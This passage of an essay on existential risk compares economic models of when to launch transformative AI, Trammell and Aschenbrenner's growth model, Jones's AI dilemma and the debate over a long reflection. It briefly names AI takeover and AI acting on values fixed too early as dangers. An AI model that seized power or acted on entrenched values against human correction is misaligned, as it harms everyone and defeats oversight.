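With *h* at 0.1 per cent and *g* at 10 per cent a year, *r* is about 1 per cent. If the transition risk starts at 10 per cent, it takes about 23 years to fall to 1 per cent.

| Background risk a year | Yearly fall in transition risk | Launch when transition risk reaches | Wait, starting from 10% | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% | 46 years | 99.4% |
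| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 23 years | 96.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 1 year | 90.0% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 10 years | 90.0% |
| 0.1% | none | launch at once | none | 90.0% |

A background risk ten times larger cuts the wait from 23 years to about one. Within Ord's own margin of error, the best wait ranges from about 12 years, if the background risk is three times his figure, to about 34, if it is a third of his figure. Getting the date slightly wrong does little harm. In the second row, launching at once gives a 90 per cent chance of surviving, waiting ten years raises it to 95.4 per cent, and the next thirteen years add only 1.4 points. Waiting a century would bring the chance back down to 90.5 per cent, barely better than launching at once.

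The case for waiting depends on whether the work reduces the transition risk. If that risk starts at 10 per cent and the annual background risk is 0.1 per cent, waiting is worthwhile only if the transition risk falls each year by more than 0.9 per cent of its current value. If the transition risk does not fall, launching immediately is the best option in the model, even if the launch is very dangerous, because a constant background risk would eventually kill everyone.

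The level of risk the rule accepts also depends on who applies it. A government that fears destruction by a rival may face a risk of 1 per cent a year when humanity as a whole faces 0.1 per cent. If it cares only about its own survival, it will launch once the transition risk falls to about 9 per cent, instead of waiting for about 1 per cent. It could then launch as soon as a new safety technique lowers the risk to 8 per cent, even though more work would have made the launch far safer for everyone.

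Binder's model counts only humanity's survival, so ordinary deaths during the wait do not affect the date. But Bostrom's 2026 model does count those deaths, which take the place of the background risk.

### Growing out of danger

Binder imagines a single launch, while the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask whether technological progress in general can end the acute risk period. In the first version, which he wrote alone, Aschenbrenner (2019) suggested that growth might raise existential risk at first and lower it later. The fuller model discussed here comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024).

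In the simplest form of the model, the yearly risk depends only on which technologies exist. Methods for engineering viruses raise it, for example, while fast vaccine development lowers it. Adding up the yearly risk over the whole future gives the cumulative risk *X*, and the chance of survival is exp(−*X*). If δ(*A*) is the yearly risk at technology level *A* and *v*(*A*) is the speed at which society passes through that level, then

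*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *v*(*A*) d*A*.

Going through a dangerous period twice as fast halves the time spent in it, and so halves the risk it contributes. People living through the acceleration may see the yearly risk rise, because dangerous inventions arrive sooner, but there are fewer dangerous years. If advanced technology never becomes safe enough, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration.

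Stopping is the worst choice in this version, because the yearly risk then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. The yearly risk was probably lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If the world were sent back enough times, one replay would presumably end in catastrophe.

None of this shows that advanced technology will ever be safe. The two economists base their case for that on wealth. As people grow richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose by dying, so they give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk rises while society is too poor to care much about it, then falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve some economists find for pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives some supporting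 evidence, including the growing share of spending that goes to health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy.

The result requires that society can reduce the yearly risk by spending all its new wealth on safety while keeping consumption constant. It also depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and people shift spending to safety fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. When γ is 1 or below, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, even under the policy the model treats as best.

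The 2024 version includes a simulation with γ at 1.5, growth of 2 per cent a year and a present risk of 0.1 per cent a year. The risk rises for about another 25 years before falling, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent. A sudden jump forward of ten years in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Careful work might achieve a larger gain. The leap multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.011, while work that cut the risk of one dangerous transition from 10 to 8 per cent would multiply it by 1.022. The delay would be worth it even if this work took ten years of standing still, which would add about 1 per cent to cumulative risk.

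### Where the growth argument fails

Suppose doubling the speed of progress multiplies the yearly transition risk by 2 to the power ζ. When ζ is 1, the yearly risk doubles but lasts half as long, so the total stays the same, as in a game of Russian roulette played faster. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) makes this assumption about AI. When ζ is above 1, going faster raises the total risk, perhaps because researchers running many dangerous experiments at once have no time to learn from each.

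In the 2024 model, policy can offset some of this. Once society is making sacrifices for safety, going faster leads it to make more. With the simulation's other parameter values, a brief acceleration then lowers cumulative risk unless ζ exceeds 5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this result depends partly on the assumption that one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses does that, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own.

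The latest version gives more weight to the danger of going too fast. In 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote that concern for survival should typically motivate speeding up. They now say that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes their explanation that this rate can be finite if transition risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

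Suppose, using invented figures, that society needs a hundred years at its present speed to reach safety. The state risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and the transition risk is 0.05 per cent a year but quadruples each time the speed doubles. At the present speed, the cumulative risk is 10 + 5 = 15 per cent. At twice the speed, it is 5 + 10, also 15 per cent. The safest speed is about 1.4 times the present one, with a cumulative risk of 14 per cent. At half the present speed, or at four times it, the risk is 22.5 per cent. Either a gradualist or an enthusiast for growth could therefore be right, depending on how fast society is already moving.

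The argument also depends on everything relevant to safety speeding up together. Treaties, public understanding and trust between governments may take a certain number of years however fast the laboratories work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if safety improves on its own schedule, faster growth can turn a chance of survival into certain catastrophe. This is the gradualist's best reply to their model, since gradualists usually ask for delay so that judgement and institutions can catch up. To make this reply, they have to identify something that improves with time and not just with technology.

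Finally, policy may be much worse than the model assumes. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that a higher risk of extinction weakens a society's incentive to prevent it, because people are less patient when the future may never come. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that advanced AI might act on values fixed before people realise that growth is raising the danger, in which case nobody may take the necessary precautions. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms competing to build AI that can do what people can. In a large enough market, the firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. These results are also theoretical, but they show that a richer society need not behave like a single careful planner.

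*AI acceleration*, a newsletter that praises the 2024 version, concludes that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. The model does not support that conclusion, because it describes an acceleration of all technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner explicitly say that delaying particular technologies may lower risk. They also present early, strict regulation of dangerous technology as one of the main benefits of getting richer sooner.

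### Security first

One gradualist answer is to end the danger quickly and change everything else slowly. Ord recommends that humanity first reach existential security, then decide its long-term future through a long reflection. On this view, governments can rush to detect new viruses or secure nuclear material without also rushing to redesign the human body or colonise the galaxy.

This works best when the defence changes little else. Countries could eradicate smallpox without changing their form of government. Superintelligence is a harder case, because a system that could prevent every engineered pandemic could also transform the economy and the balance of power within a few years. People would then have to limit what they used it for, and keep to those limits even while competing with rivals who did not.

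Society can spend more on safety without getting richer first. This helps answer a further objection from the growth argument, that if safety depends on wealth, slowing everything else will slow safety as well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that caring more about the future affects policy in much the same way as being richer. They cite Ord's estimate that the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, although they think this misses much relevant spending, including the cost of regulation. Spending a hundred times as much would have taken about 0.01 per cent of world output, or roughly two days' growth at 2 per cent a year.

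Nobody knows how much safer the extra money would make us, and some of it might go to projects that do nothing. Still, gradualists can agree with Trammell and Aschenbrenner on a good deal. The two economists support measures that target a particular danger without slowing general progress much, and delaying one hazardous line of research while medicine and farming continue to improve may well qualify.

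### Many small defences

Another answer is that security can be built up in stages. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* recommends differential technological development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Protections against pandemics could include better ventilation, stockpiles of masks, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and factories ready to make vaccines. If three such measures each stop half of the outbreaks that get past the others, an eighth of the danger remains.

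In Binder's model, small defences also make waiting less dangerous. Halving the background risk from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent a year lengthens the best wait from 23 to 30 years and raises the chance of survival from 96.7 to 98 per cent. A gradualist who wants more time to make a technology safe should therefore be among the strongest supporters of these defences.

Small defences might even make a launch unnecessary. Binder's recommendation to launch at any level of danger assumed that the background risk never falls. If new defences instead halved that risk every fifty years, starting from 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have about a 93 per cent chance of surviving over the whole future without a launch. That is better than launching with a fixed 10 per cent chance of disaster, but worse than the 96.7 per cent chance from waiting 23 years while the launch gets steadily safer.

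The improvement would be hard to sustain. Halving the risk every fifty years for centuries would require new defences to keep ahead of new weapons, and no record is long enough to show that this can be done. Layers of defence may also fail together, as when a war closes both vaccine factories and border checks at once. And if a danger can start in any one country, protecting most countries may only shift it to the others.

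### Whoever carries out the rescue

Trying to end a period of acute risk quickly can cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous uses of atomic energy. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the authority was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. In those years, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the Americans should be ready to threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. Such a threat might have prevented the nuclear arms race and decades of state risk, but if it had failed, it could have started the war that Russell wanted to avoid.

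Success would also have been dangerous, because a government that could impose safety on the whole world could impose other things too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers of a rapid advance in AI, alongside a takeover by AI itself. The surveillance that Bostrom considered has the same problem. In a discussion under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reader pointed out that Bostrom meant there is a strong reason to want surveillance in a vulnerable world, that other reasons might outweigh it, and that he discussed the dangers himself. The essay's author accepted the correction but still thought Bostrom was wrong about that reason.

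Permanent tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, so it belongs in the transition risk. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the people who end the background danger use their position to rule everyone permanently, and that technical work does nothing to reduce it. In Binder's model, with the values from the second row of the table, the best wait rises only from about 23 years to 24, but the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe falls from 96.7 to 92 per cent. Defences that halve the risk every fifty years give a slightly higher chance, 93 per cent, so if they were available, launching at any date would lower humanity's chances.

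Waiting longer helps only if the 5 per cent risk falls, so gradualists would have to use the time to reduce it, for instance by giving several governments a veto over how the technology is used, or by agreeing before the launch on when emergency powers will end. Such safeguards may slow the launch, but on these numbers removing the 5 per cent risk would be worth several decades of further delay.

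## The long reflection: postponing only what cannot be undone

Putting security first leaves open what humanity should do once it is safe. In the long reflection that Ord proposes in *The Precipice*, people would work out what kind of future is best before creating it. Medicine, trade and science would continue, and people would postpone only the steps they could never undo.

### What would stop and what would go on

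Ord wants people to be fairly sure of their broad aims before they do anything that could lock in much of humanity's future. His examples include genetically improving the human body, letting people adopt new biological forms, and settling other galaxies. He guesses that the thinking would take centuries or more (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). He compares it to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries while ordinary life went on.

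The reflection has no fixed end, and it would not have to settle every question in ethics. Each decision could go ahead once people were confident enough about it. Ord set a high standard for that confidence in a 2020 interview, saying people should look for conclusions that others would still accept in a thousand years. Until then he would keep as many options open as possible. He even suggests making deliberate extinction very hard to choose instead of ruling it out forever, in case people one day find a good reason for it.

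William MacAskill, a philosopher then at Oxford, described a grander version in interviews in 2018. He imagined ten billion people debating for ten thousand years, and in another instance suggested a million. Humanity would first reduce extinction risk almost to zero, and perhaps also end poverty and the other most serious problems of the present. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would make the judgements, at least at first. He thought it reckless to tell a clever AI to work out what is right and then do it.

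MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* puts more weight on experiment. Different societies would live in different ways, and people's moves between them would give some evidence about which are better. He also wanted to stop any one society from dominating the rest, possibly by limiting how populous a country could become. Such a limit would undermine part of the experiment, because a country that millions of people wanted to join might have to turn them away, and the number of arrivals would then be weak evidence of how good it was to live there.

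### How much a safe future could miss

Spending centuries on reflection is worthwhile only if humanity would otherwise do much worse than it could. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for Forethought, MacAskill (2025) argues that it probably would. He puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10 per cent of the value of the best future it could feasibly reach.

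If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and surviving futures are on average 10 per cent as good as the best, the expected value of the future is 8 per cent of the best. Removing all risk of extinction would raise that to 10 per cent, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large. Even a modest improvement in surviving futures, from 10 to 12.5 per cent of the best, would be worth as much as removing the risk of extinction.

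A peaceful, rich civilisation could still miss nine-tenths of what was possible. One reason MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse consider is that value may be a product of several factors, so that doing badly on one greatly reduces the total. If there were five such factors and a civilisation got each of them 60 per cent right, it would achieve only about 8 per cent of the possible value.

The blog post *For A Deep Reflection* gives an example from population ethics. One theory adds up everyone's well-being, while another counts only well-being above some threshold and subtracts for lives that fall below it. A universe full of barely happy minds could be the best outcome on the first theory and a terrible one on the second, and a civilisation that chose the wrong theory might never notice.

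MacAskill's 10 per cent is a judgement about values as much as a forecast. Someone who thinks almost any free and prosperous future is close to the best will put the figure much higher and see less reason to wait. MacAskill says the strongest argument against his approach is that improving the quality of the future may be harder than preventing extinction.

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one form of viatopia, his term for a state in which society can steer itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) objects that companies are racing to build superintelligence while almost nobody has described what should come after it. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued against choosing a particular utopia now because doing so could make today's mistakes permanent.

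Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, which summarises a paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, warns that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become fixed this century. If they did, a society that planned to reflect later might find the main questions already settled. MacAskill's remedies include making important commitments explicitly temporary and slowing the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI.

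### What deliberation has to achieve

Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. The same calculation works for improving humanity's values, with the share of the best possible value that humanity would achieve replacing its chance of survival. If that share starts at MacAskill's 10 per cent and the future lasts a billion years, one extra point would justify a delay of about 91 million years, because it adds a tenth to the value humanity would otherwise achieve. MacAskill's ten thousand years are far shorter, the same share of a billion years as seven hours are of an 80-year life.

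But nobody can promise that the extra point will come.

| Effect of deliberation on the future's value | Longest worthwhile delay, starting from 99% | Longest worthwhile delay, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to add one point | 10 million years | 91 million years |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of adding one point | 10,000 years | 100,000 years |
| The same, with a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing one point | 5,000 years | 50,000 years |
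| Equal chances of adding and losing one point | none | none |

Even a small chance that deliberation will improve people's values is enough to justify centuries of it, as long as the chance that it will damage those values is smaller. If damage is more likely than improvement, even a day of deliberation is unjustified.

These figures also assume that waiting is safe. Even Ord's low estimate of the extinction risk from natural causes such as asteroids is one in a million a year. If settling other stars would end those risks, staying at home for ten thousand years carries about a 1 per cent chance of extinction, which cancels a guaranteed gain from 99 to 100 per cent. If the chance of that gain is only one in a thousand, the longest worthwhile wait falls from ten thousand years to about ten. A very long reflection therefore needs defences that reduce risk below its natural level.

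There is little direct evidence about whether deliberation would help. MacAskill points out that Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, so clever people today are probably making mistakes of similar size. That shows there is room for improvement, but not that debate would bring it about. Haiti ended slavery by revolt and the United States ended it by war, although in both cases people had argued against it on moral grounds for decades.

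*The Long (Self-)Correction* is less hopeful than MacAskill. It argues that people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, do not realise how bad they are, and would need a long process, which might fail, to correct these flaws. A reader who replied to *For A Deep Reflection* added that errors pile up when people reason for a long time without testing their conclusions. If each step of an argument has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that twenty steps are all right is only about 36 per cent. MacAskill's social experiments would provide some of these tests.

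Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, makes a different objection. If careful and compassionate people control the future, they have already avoided most of the worst outcomes. He worries that events will pass a point of no return before such people take charge, and a plan for what they should do once they do would not protect against that.

### Relief now, transformation later

How much people alive today would lose from a long reflection depends on what it postpones. They would lose almost nothing if it postponed only the settlement of galaxies, but if it also postponed cures, nearly all of them would be dead within a century.

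This is the gradualists' central answer to the objection from delay. They can ask for cures and an end to poverty immediately, and for caution only about changes that are irreversible or that alter minds and values. Changes to minds need special care because they also change the people who judge the results. If a treatment made people less curious and content to be so, a survey afterwards would show high satisfaction. A malaria vaccine doesn't raise this problem, because the people it saves can still say whether they want the programme to continue, and a country can stop using the vaccine.

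Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays of 2008 and 2009 on "fun theory" suggest another version of this answer. Fun theory asks what would keep life worth living once people had solved its worst problems. Yudkowsky did not want to delay solving them. In an earlier essay, he argued that saving someone aged 70 or 150 from death is good for the same reason that saving a child is, and that this reason applies at every age. But he thought people should change their surroundings before altering their own minds. "Growing Up is Hard" argues that the parts of the brain evolved to work together, so improving one part could upset the others.

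He was just as careful about making new minds. In "Can't Unbirth a Child", he wrote that he would rather the first superintelligence not be a conscious being, because nobody could take back the decision to create one.

Ord wants time so that people can find out what is best. Yudkowsky also thinks that growing in stages is part of what makes a life good. He wants each person's life to keep getting better, with some improvements coming as surprises. Someone who received them all on the first day would have nothing left to look forward to. On this view, people would have reason to go slowly even if they already knew what was best.

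Yudkowsky's version also needs less agreement, because each person can choose a pace. But if people who grow quickly win all the jobs and elections, someone who wants to spend fifty years getting used to a slightly better memory may no longer be free to do so.

### Is a cure for ageing relief or transformation?

Bostrom puts deaths from ageing at 37 million a year. At that rate, a cure that had to wait for a century of reflection would come too late for about 3.7 billion people, so it matters a great deal whether the cure counts as something that cannot be undone.

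A cure for ageing would mostly do what ordinary medicine does. Ageing kills people through heart disease, cancer, dementia and infections that a younger body would survive. A drug that repaired the underlying damage would treat all of these and so lengthen life. A government that wanted the treatment without the longer lives would have to tell doctors to stop treating patients at some age, say 120. Average life expectancy worldwide has also risen before, from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 today. That changed families, work and pensions enormously, and hardly anyone now thinks that people in 1900 should have postponed it to reflect.

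A complete cure would go much further. If people kept a young adult's risk of death, about one in a thousand a year, they would live for a thousand years on average. Nobody could save enough in a forty-year career to retire for the other nine centuries. A family might have thirty generations alive at once. The population would grow, though perhaps less than people fear. If couples had 1.5 children on average and nobody ever died, each generation would be a quarter smaller than the last, and the population would level off at roughly 22 billion, or higher if people used their extra centuries to have more children.

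The effect on politics is the most worrying. Stalin, Mao and Franco all held power until they died, and in each country major reforms followed within a few years. A dictator who didn't age might never leave. Death also makes room for new people in science. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay and two fellow economists studied the early deaths of leading life scientists. Afterwards, researchers who had never worked with the dead scientist published about 8 per cent more in the field, and their papers were unusually likely to become influential.

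But living people can change their minds as well. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 70 per cent in 2021. About two-fifths of American adults in 2021 had come of age since 1996. Even if all of them had supported same-sex marriage, total support would have been under 60 per cent had older adults stayed at 27 per cent. Many older Americans must therefore have changed their minds.

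The principle of postponing irreversible decisions does not settle whether to provide the treatment. Individuals could stop taking it, but a government could hardly withdraw it from everyone without killing people, so providing it would be permanent in practice. Refusing it is also permanent for everyone who dies in the meantime.

The timing of the effects is a better guide. A cure for ageing would save lives in its first year but change society over decades. After ten years without deaths from ageing, the world would have about 370 million extra people, an increase of less than 5 per cent. A ruler who was 75 when the cure arrived would then be 85, an age some rulers already reach. That would leave time to set term limits and rework pensions after the cure came into use. A reader of Hanson's criticism of the long reflection suggested aiming first for a lifespan of ten thousand years and deciding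 about longer lives later.

So the cure belongs with relief, and the rules about who holds power need attention at the same time. The weakness in this answer is that dictators will not accept term limits. Someone who takes an impersonal view and expects an enormous future could reply that even a one-in-a-thousand increase in the chance of permanent tyranny outweighs the deaths caused by waiting. But that would justify holding back the cure only if people used the wait to build protections they could not build just as well in the first decades after the cure arrived.

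### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson attacked the whole idea in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argues that irreversible change is normal. Many people make small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades the result is too hard to reverse. People built cities around cars through many separate decisions, for example, and rebuilding them now would be extremely expensive. To stop all such changes for centuries, an authority would have to interfere in far more of life than it would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thinks such an authority would deserve the name "world government".

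He also fears that the reflection would never end. People who grew up in a static world of debate might come to think it ideal. If leaving it required a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal. Japan is a partial precedent. Its rulers restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries and began to open the country only after American warships arrived in 1853, but a world authority would face no such outside pressure.

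Suppose, as before, that deliberation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of improving a 99 per cent future by one point, and add a 1 in 100,000 chance that humanity stagnates in the reflection forever and loses nearly everything. The longest worthwhile delay then falls from ten thousand years to about a hundred. For someone who starts from MacAskill's 10 per cent, the same danger lowers the limit only from 100,000 years to 90,000.

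Part of the answer is that Ord wants only the "bare minimum" of binding international rules, enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone's future, rather than a ban on all irreversible change. He also warns that a single world state could lead to permanent tyranny. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, so on this reading their positions are fairly close. They still disagree about slow cultural change, which could shift a civilisation's values as thoroughly as any single decision and which no minimal set of rules would cover.

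Narrow postponement has worked without a world government. Twelve countries agreed in 1959 to set aside their disputes over territory in Antarctica and keep the continent for peaceful use, and a later agreement banned mining there. Scientists have kept working there throughout. It helped that Antarctica is cold, remote and expensive to exploit.

How strict enforcement must be depends on what a single violation can do. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had broken the rules, and a court later sent him to prison, but two children cannot change the human species. A government could tolerate an occasional failure of that kind while it debated the general policy. But if one group launched a self-copying spacecraft at close to the speed of light, nobody could catch it, and the rule would have failed completely.

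A simpler way to guard against an endless reflection is to let each restriction expire unless a large majority renews it. A small group could then no longer keep a restriction in place, but it could end one early by refusing to renew it. People would therefore have to decide whether they feared lifting a restriction too early more than keeping it too long. Expiry seems the better default for medical treatments, since patients can die waiting for them, but most people might want a restriction on launching self-copying spacecraft to be hard to lift.

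### Stocker's criticisms

Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), which Hanson quotes, argues that the plan makes decisions in the wrong order. To remove the risk of nuclear war, humanity might need a world government or a single dominant power, but creating either is the kind of momentous step that the reflection was supposed to consider first. MacAskill also expected people with enhanced intelligence to take part, but whether to enhance people is one of the main questions the reflection is meant to consider.

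This is a serious objection to any very secure starting point. The best reply is that some protective measures close off fewer options than others. Governments can stockpile vaccines and sign arms treaties that lapse without permanently settling who rules the world. A permanent global authority closes off many more options, and Stocker's objection grows stronger the harder the danger is to control by modest means. MichaelA hopes that a humanity that managed to reach the reflection would have learned on the way how to prevent irreversible mistakes, while Stocker worries about what it might have given up to get there.

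He also doubts that people would keep to the plan. Ten thousand years is 500 generations, and each would have to give up possible gains for descendants further from it in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Separating relief from transformation removes much of this sacrifice, because those generations would still get new medicines and higher incomes. Ending ageing would also help, since the people who waited could live to see at least part of the result. But Stocker points out that such long lives are themselves a question for the reflection.

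Competition is harder to deal with. Humanity would lose almost nothing if everyone waited a year, but a group that waits while its rivals set out may lose almost everything. Anyone who expects others to break an agreement to wait therefore has reason to break it first, and Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could maintain it. Agreeing beforehand on how to divide the universe could weaken this incentive. MacAskill has suggested giving all living people equal shares, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. That would remove the advantage of arriving first, if anyone could enforce the shares against a group that had already left.

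A much shorter reflection would reduce the strain. *For A Deep Reflection* predicts that AI could make more progress in a few years than people could make in a thousand, and says that Ord never meant his proposal to be exact. Stocker had considered a similar idea and replied that humanity could still make an irreversible mistake while building the AI. People would also need time to check and accept the AI's conclusions, since simply obeying it would be what MacAskill called reckless.

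The reader who replied to *For A Deep Reflection* would rather think and expand at the same time. That makes sense on Earth, where a society can observe the results of a change and reverse it. But expanding to other stars during the reflection would defeat much of its purpose. A colony a thousand light years away would learn the conclusion a thousand years after people on Earth reached it, and might not want to comply.

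Finally, Stocker thinks there may be no answer for the long reflection to find. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some real goods exclude one another. No society could have fully combined the political freedom Athens offered its citizens with Sparta's discipline and common purpose, and longer debate would not make them compatible.

MacAskill's version can still work despite this, because he allows for a compromise in which different parts of civilisation pursue different goods, and the universe is large enough for that. People would still have to agree on what to forbid everywhere, such as slavery or creating minds to make them suffer, and on whether children may leave the part they were born in.

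## Jones's model: what extinction risk faster growth would justify

Slower change means lower incomes as well as more deaths, and lost income is hard to compare with a risk of extinction. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, found a way to compare them in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024). He imagined an AI that makes the economy grow much faster but might kill everyone, and asked how long a society should run it before switching it off.

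### When to switch it off

In the simple version of the model, consumption per person grows by *g* = 10 per cent a year while the AI runs and stays constant otherwise. Jones's growth rate is generous to AI, since American incomes have grown by about 2 per cent a year for the past 150 years. Each year the AI runs, there is also a chance δ of human extinction. He tries 1 and 2 per cent for δ, and says he made both figures up for illustration.

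If society runs the AI for *T* years, consumption rises from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance of survival is e^(−δ*T*). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

Jones also needs a value for a year of life. Americans value it at about $250,000, judging by the figures economists use for the value of a life, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption, a ratio Jones calls *v*.

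Running the AI for one more year costs δ × *v* and gains *g*, both measured as a share of consumption. At a risk of 1 per cent, the cost is 6 per cent and the gain is 10 per cent, so the AI should run. But life becomes more valuable relative to income as people get richer. Society should stop when

*v*(*c*) = *g* / δ,

which here means when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. The size of the population and the discount rate both cancel out, because extinction and higher income would each affect everyone from then on.

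If the extinction risk is 2 per cent a year, the loss in the first year is 12 per cent, and society should never switch the AI on. With 10 per cent growth, the highest acceptable risk is about 1.7 per cent a year.

### Forty years or four and a half

How long the AI should run depends on how quickly life gains value as people get richer. Jones uses a standard utility function, which gives a person's well-being at each level of consumption:

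*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or *ū* + ln *c* when γ = 1.

As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work on growth, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The constant *ū* sets how good it is to be alive at all, with death counted as zero. From this function, the value of a year of life is

*v*(*c*) = *ū* × *c*^(γ−1) + 1 / (1 − γ), or *ū* + ln *c* when γ = 1.

Today's consumption is set at 1. If γ is 1, *ū* must be 6 to match the American figure. *v* then reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, so consumption must rise about 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10 per cent growth. If γ is 2, *ū* must be 7, and *v* is 7*c* − 1. *v* then reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or 57 per cent above today's level, which takes only four and a half years at the same growth rate.

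| γ | Best running time | Consumption afterwards | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 67% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 96% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 98% |

These results assume an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year. With γ at 1.5, the value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the same calculation gives about eight years and a 92 per cent chance of survival.

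The answers differ so much because γ determines how much people gain from becoming richer. The 40-year run carries a one-in-three chance of extinction, and utility starts at 6 whether γ is 1 or 2. If γ is 1, survivors have a utility of 10, and a 67 per cent chance of 10 is worth 6.7, so the gamble is a good one. If γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, which can never exceed 7 however rich people become. Survivors then have a utility of 6.98, an improvement of about a sixth, and a 67 per cent chance of that is worth only 4.7, so the gamble is a bad one.

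Some people expect AI to bring a "singularity", in which growth accelerates without limit. If γ is 2 and incomes would otherwise stay the same, society should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, even to get infinite consumption immediately. If γ is 1, it should accept any chance short of certainty. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and economists usually use values of γ above 1.

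### Longer lives are worth more than higher incomes

In the second version of the model, society chooses once between adopting the AI permanently and never adopting it. All the danger comes at the moment of adoption, so it is a transition risk. Without the AI, incomes grow by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. With it, incomes grow by 10 per cent a year, and medical advances may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200.

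The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept. The third row applies Jones's formula to a case he does not report, in which the AI halves the death rate but leaves growth at 2 per cent.

| What the AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Half the death rate, ordinary growth | 28% | 26% | 25% |
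| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

The figure of about 25 per cent can be worked out from how quickly a benefit loses value in the model. It loses 2 per cent for each year people wait for it, 1 percentage point because of discounting and 1 because they may die first. A steady benefit of 1 a year is therefore worth 50 in total. Halving the death rate lowers the yearly loss to 1.5 per cent and raises the total to about 67. A 25 per cent chance of losing everything reduces the expected total by about 17, back to 50.

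Extra income is worth less to people the richer they are, but an extra year of life doesn't lose value in the same way. If γ is 2 or more, the objection to delay therefore rests mostly on the people who would die during it, and much less on lost income. Gradualists would find it much harder to defend postponing cures than postponing a tenfold rise in rich people's incomes, since rich people would give up very little by waiting for the money.

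Jones compares adopting AI now with never having it, whereas gradualists usually want it later and safer. His result therefore doesn't show that society should launch AI with a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone. Suppose γ is 2, the AI would bring both benefits in the last row, and the risk is 10 per cent. On Jones's assumptions, society should prefer adopting it now to never adopting it. But society should wait if a year's delay would cut the risk by more than about half a percentage point. Jones agrees that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered, and says that calculations like his apply once it cannot.

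The choice between now and never also explains a strange result about future generations. When Jones discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with γ at 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy more. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the same change in discounting raises the acceptable risk from about 30 to 91 per cent, because refusing the AI leaves every later generation with shorter lives and, with the birth rate held constant, a permanently smaller population. If people could have the same medicine a century later, refusing it now would not shorten the lives of every later generation.

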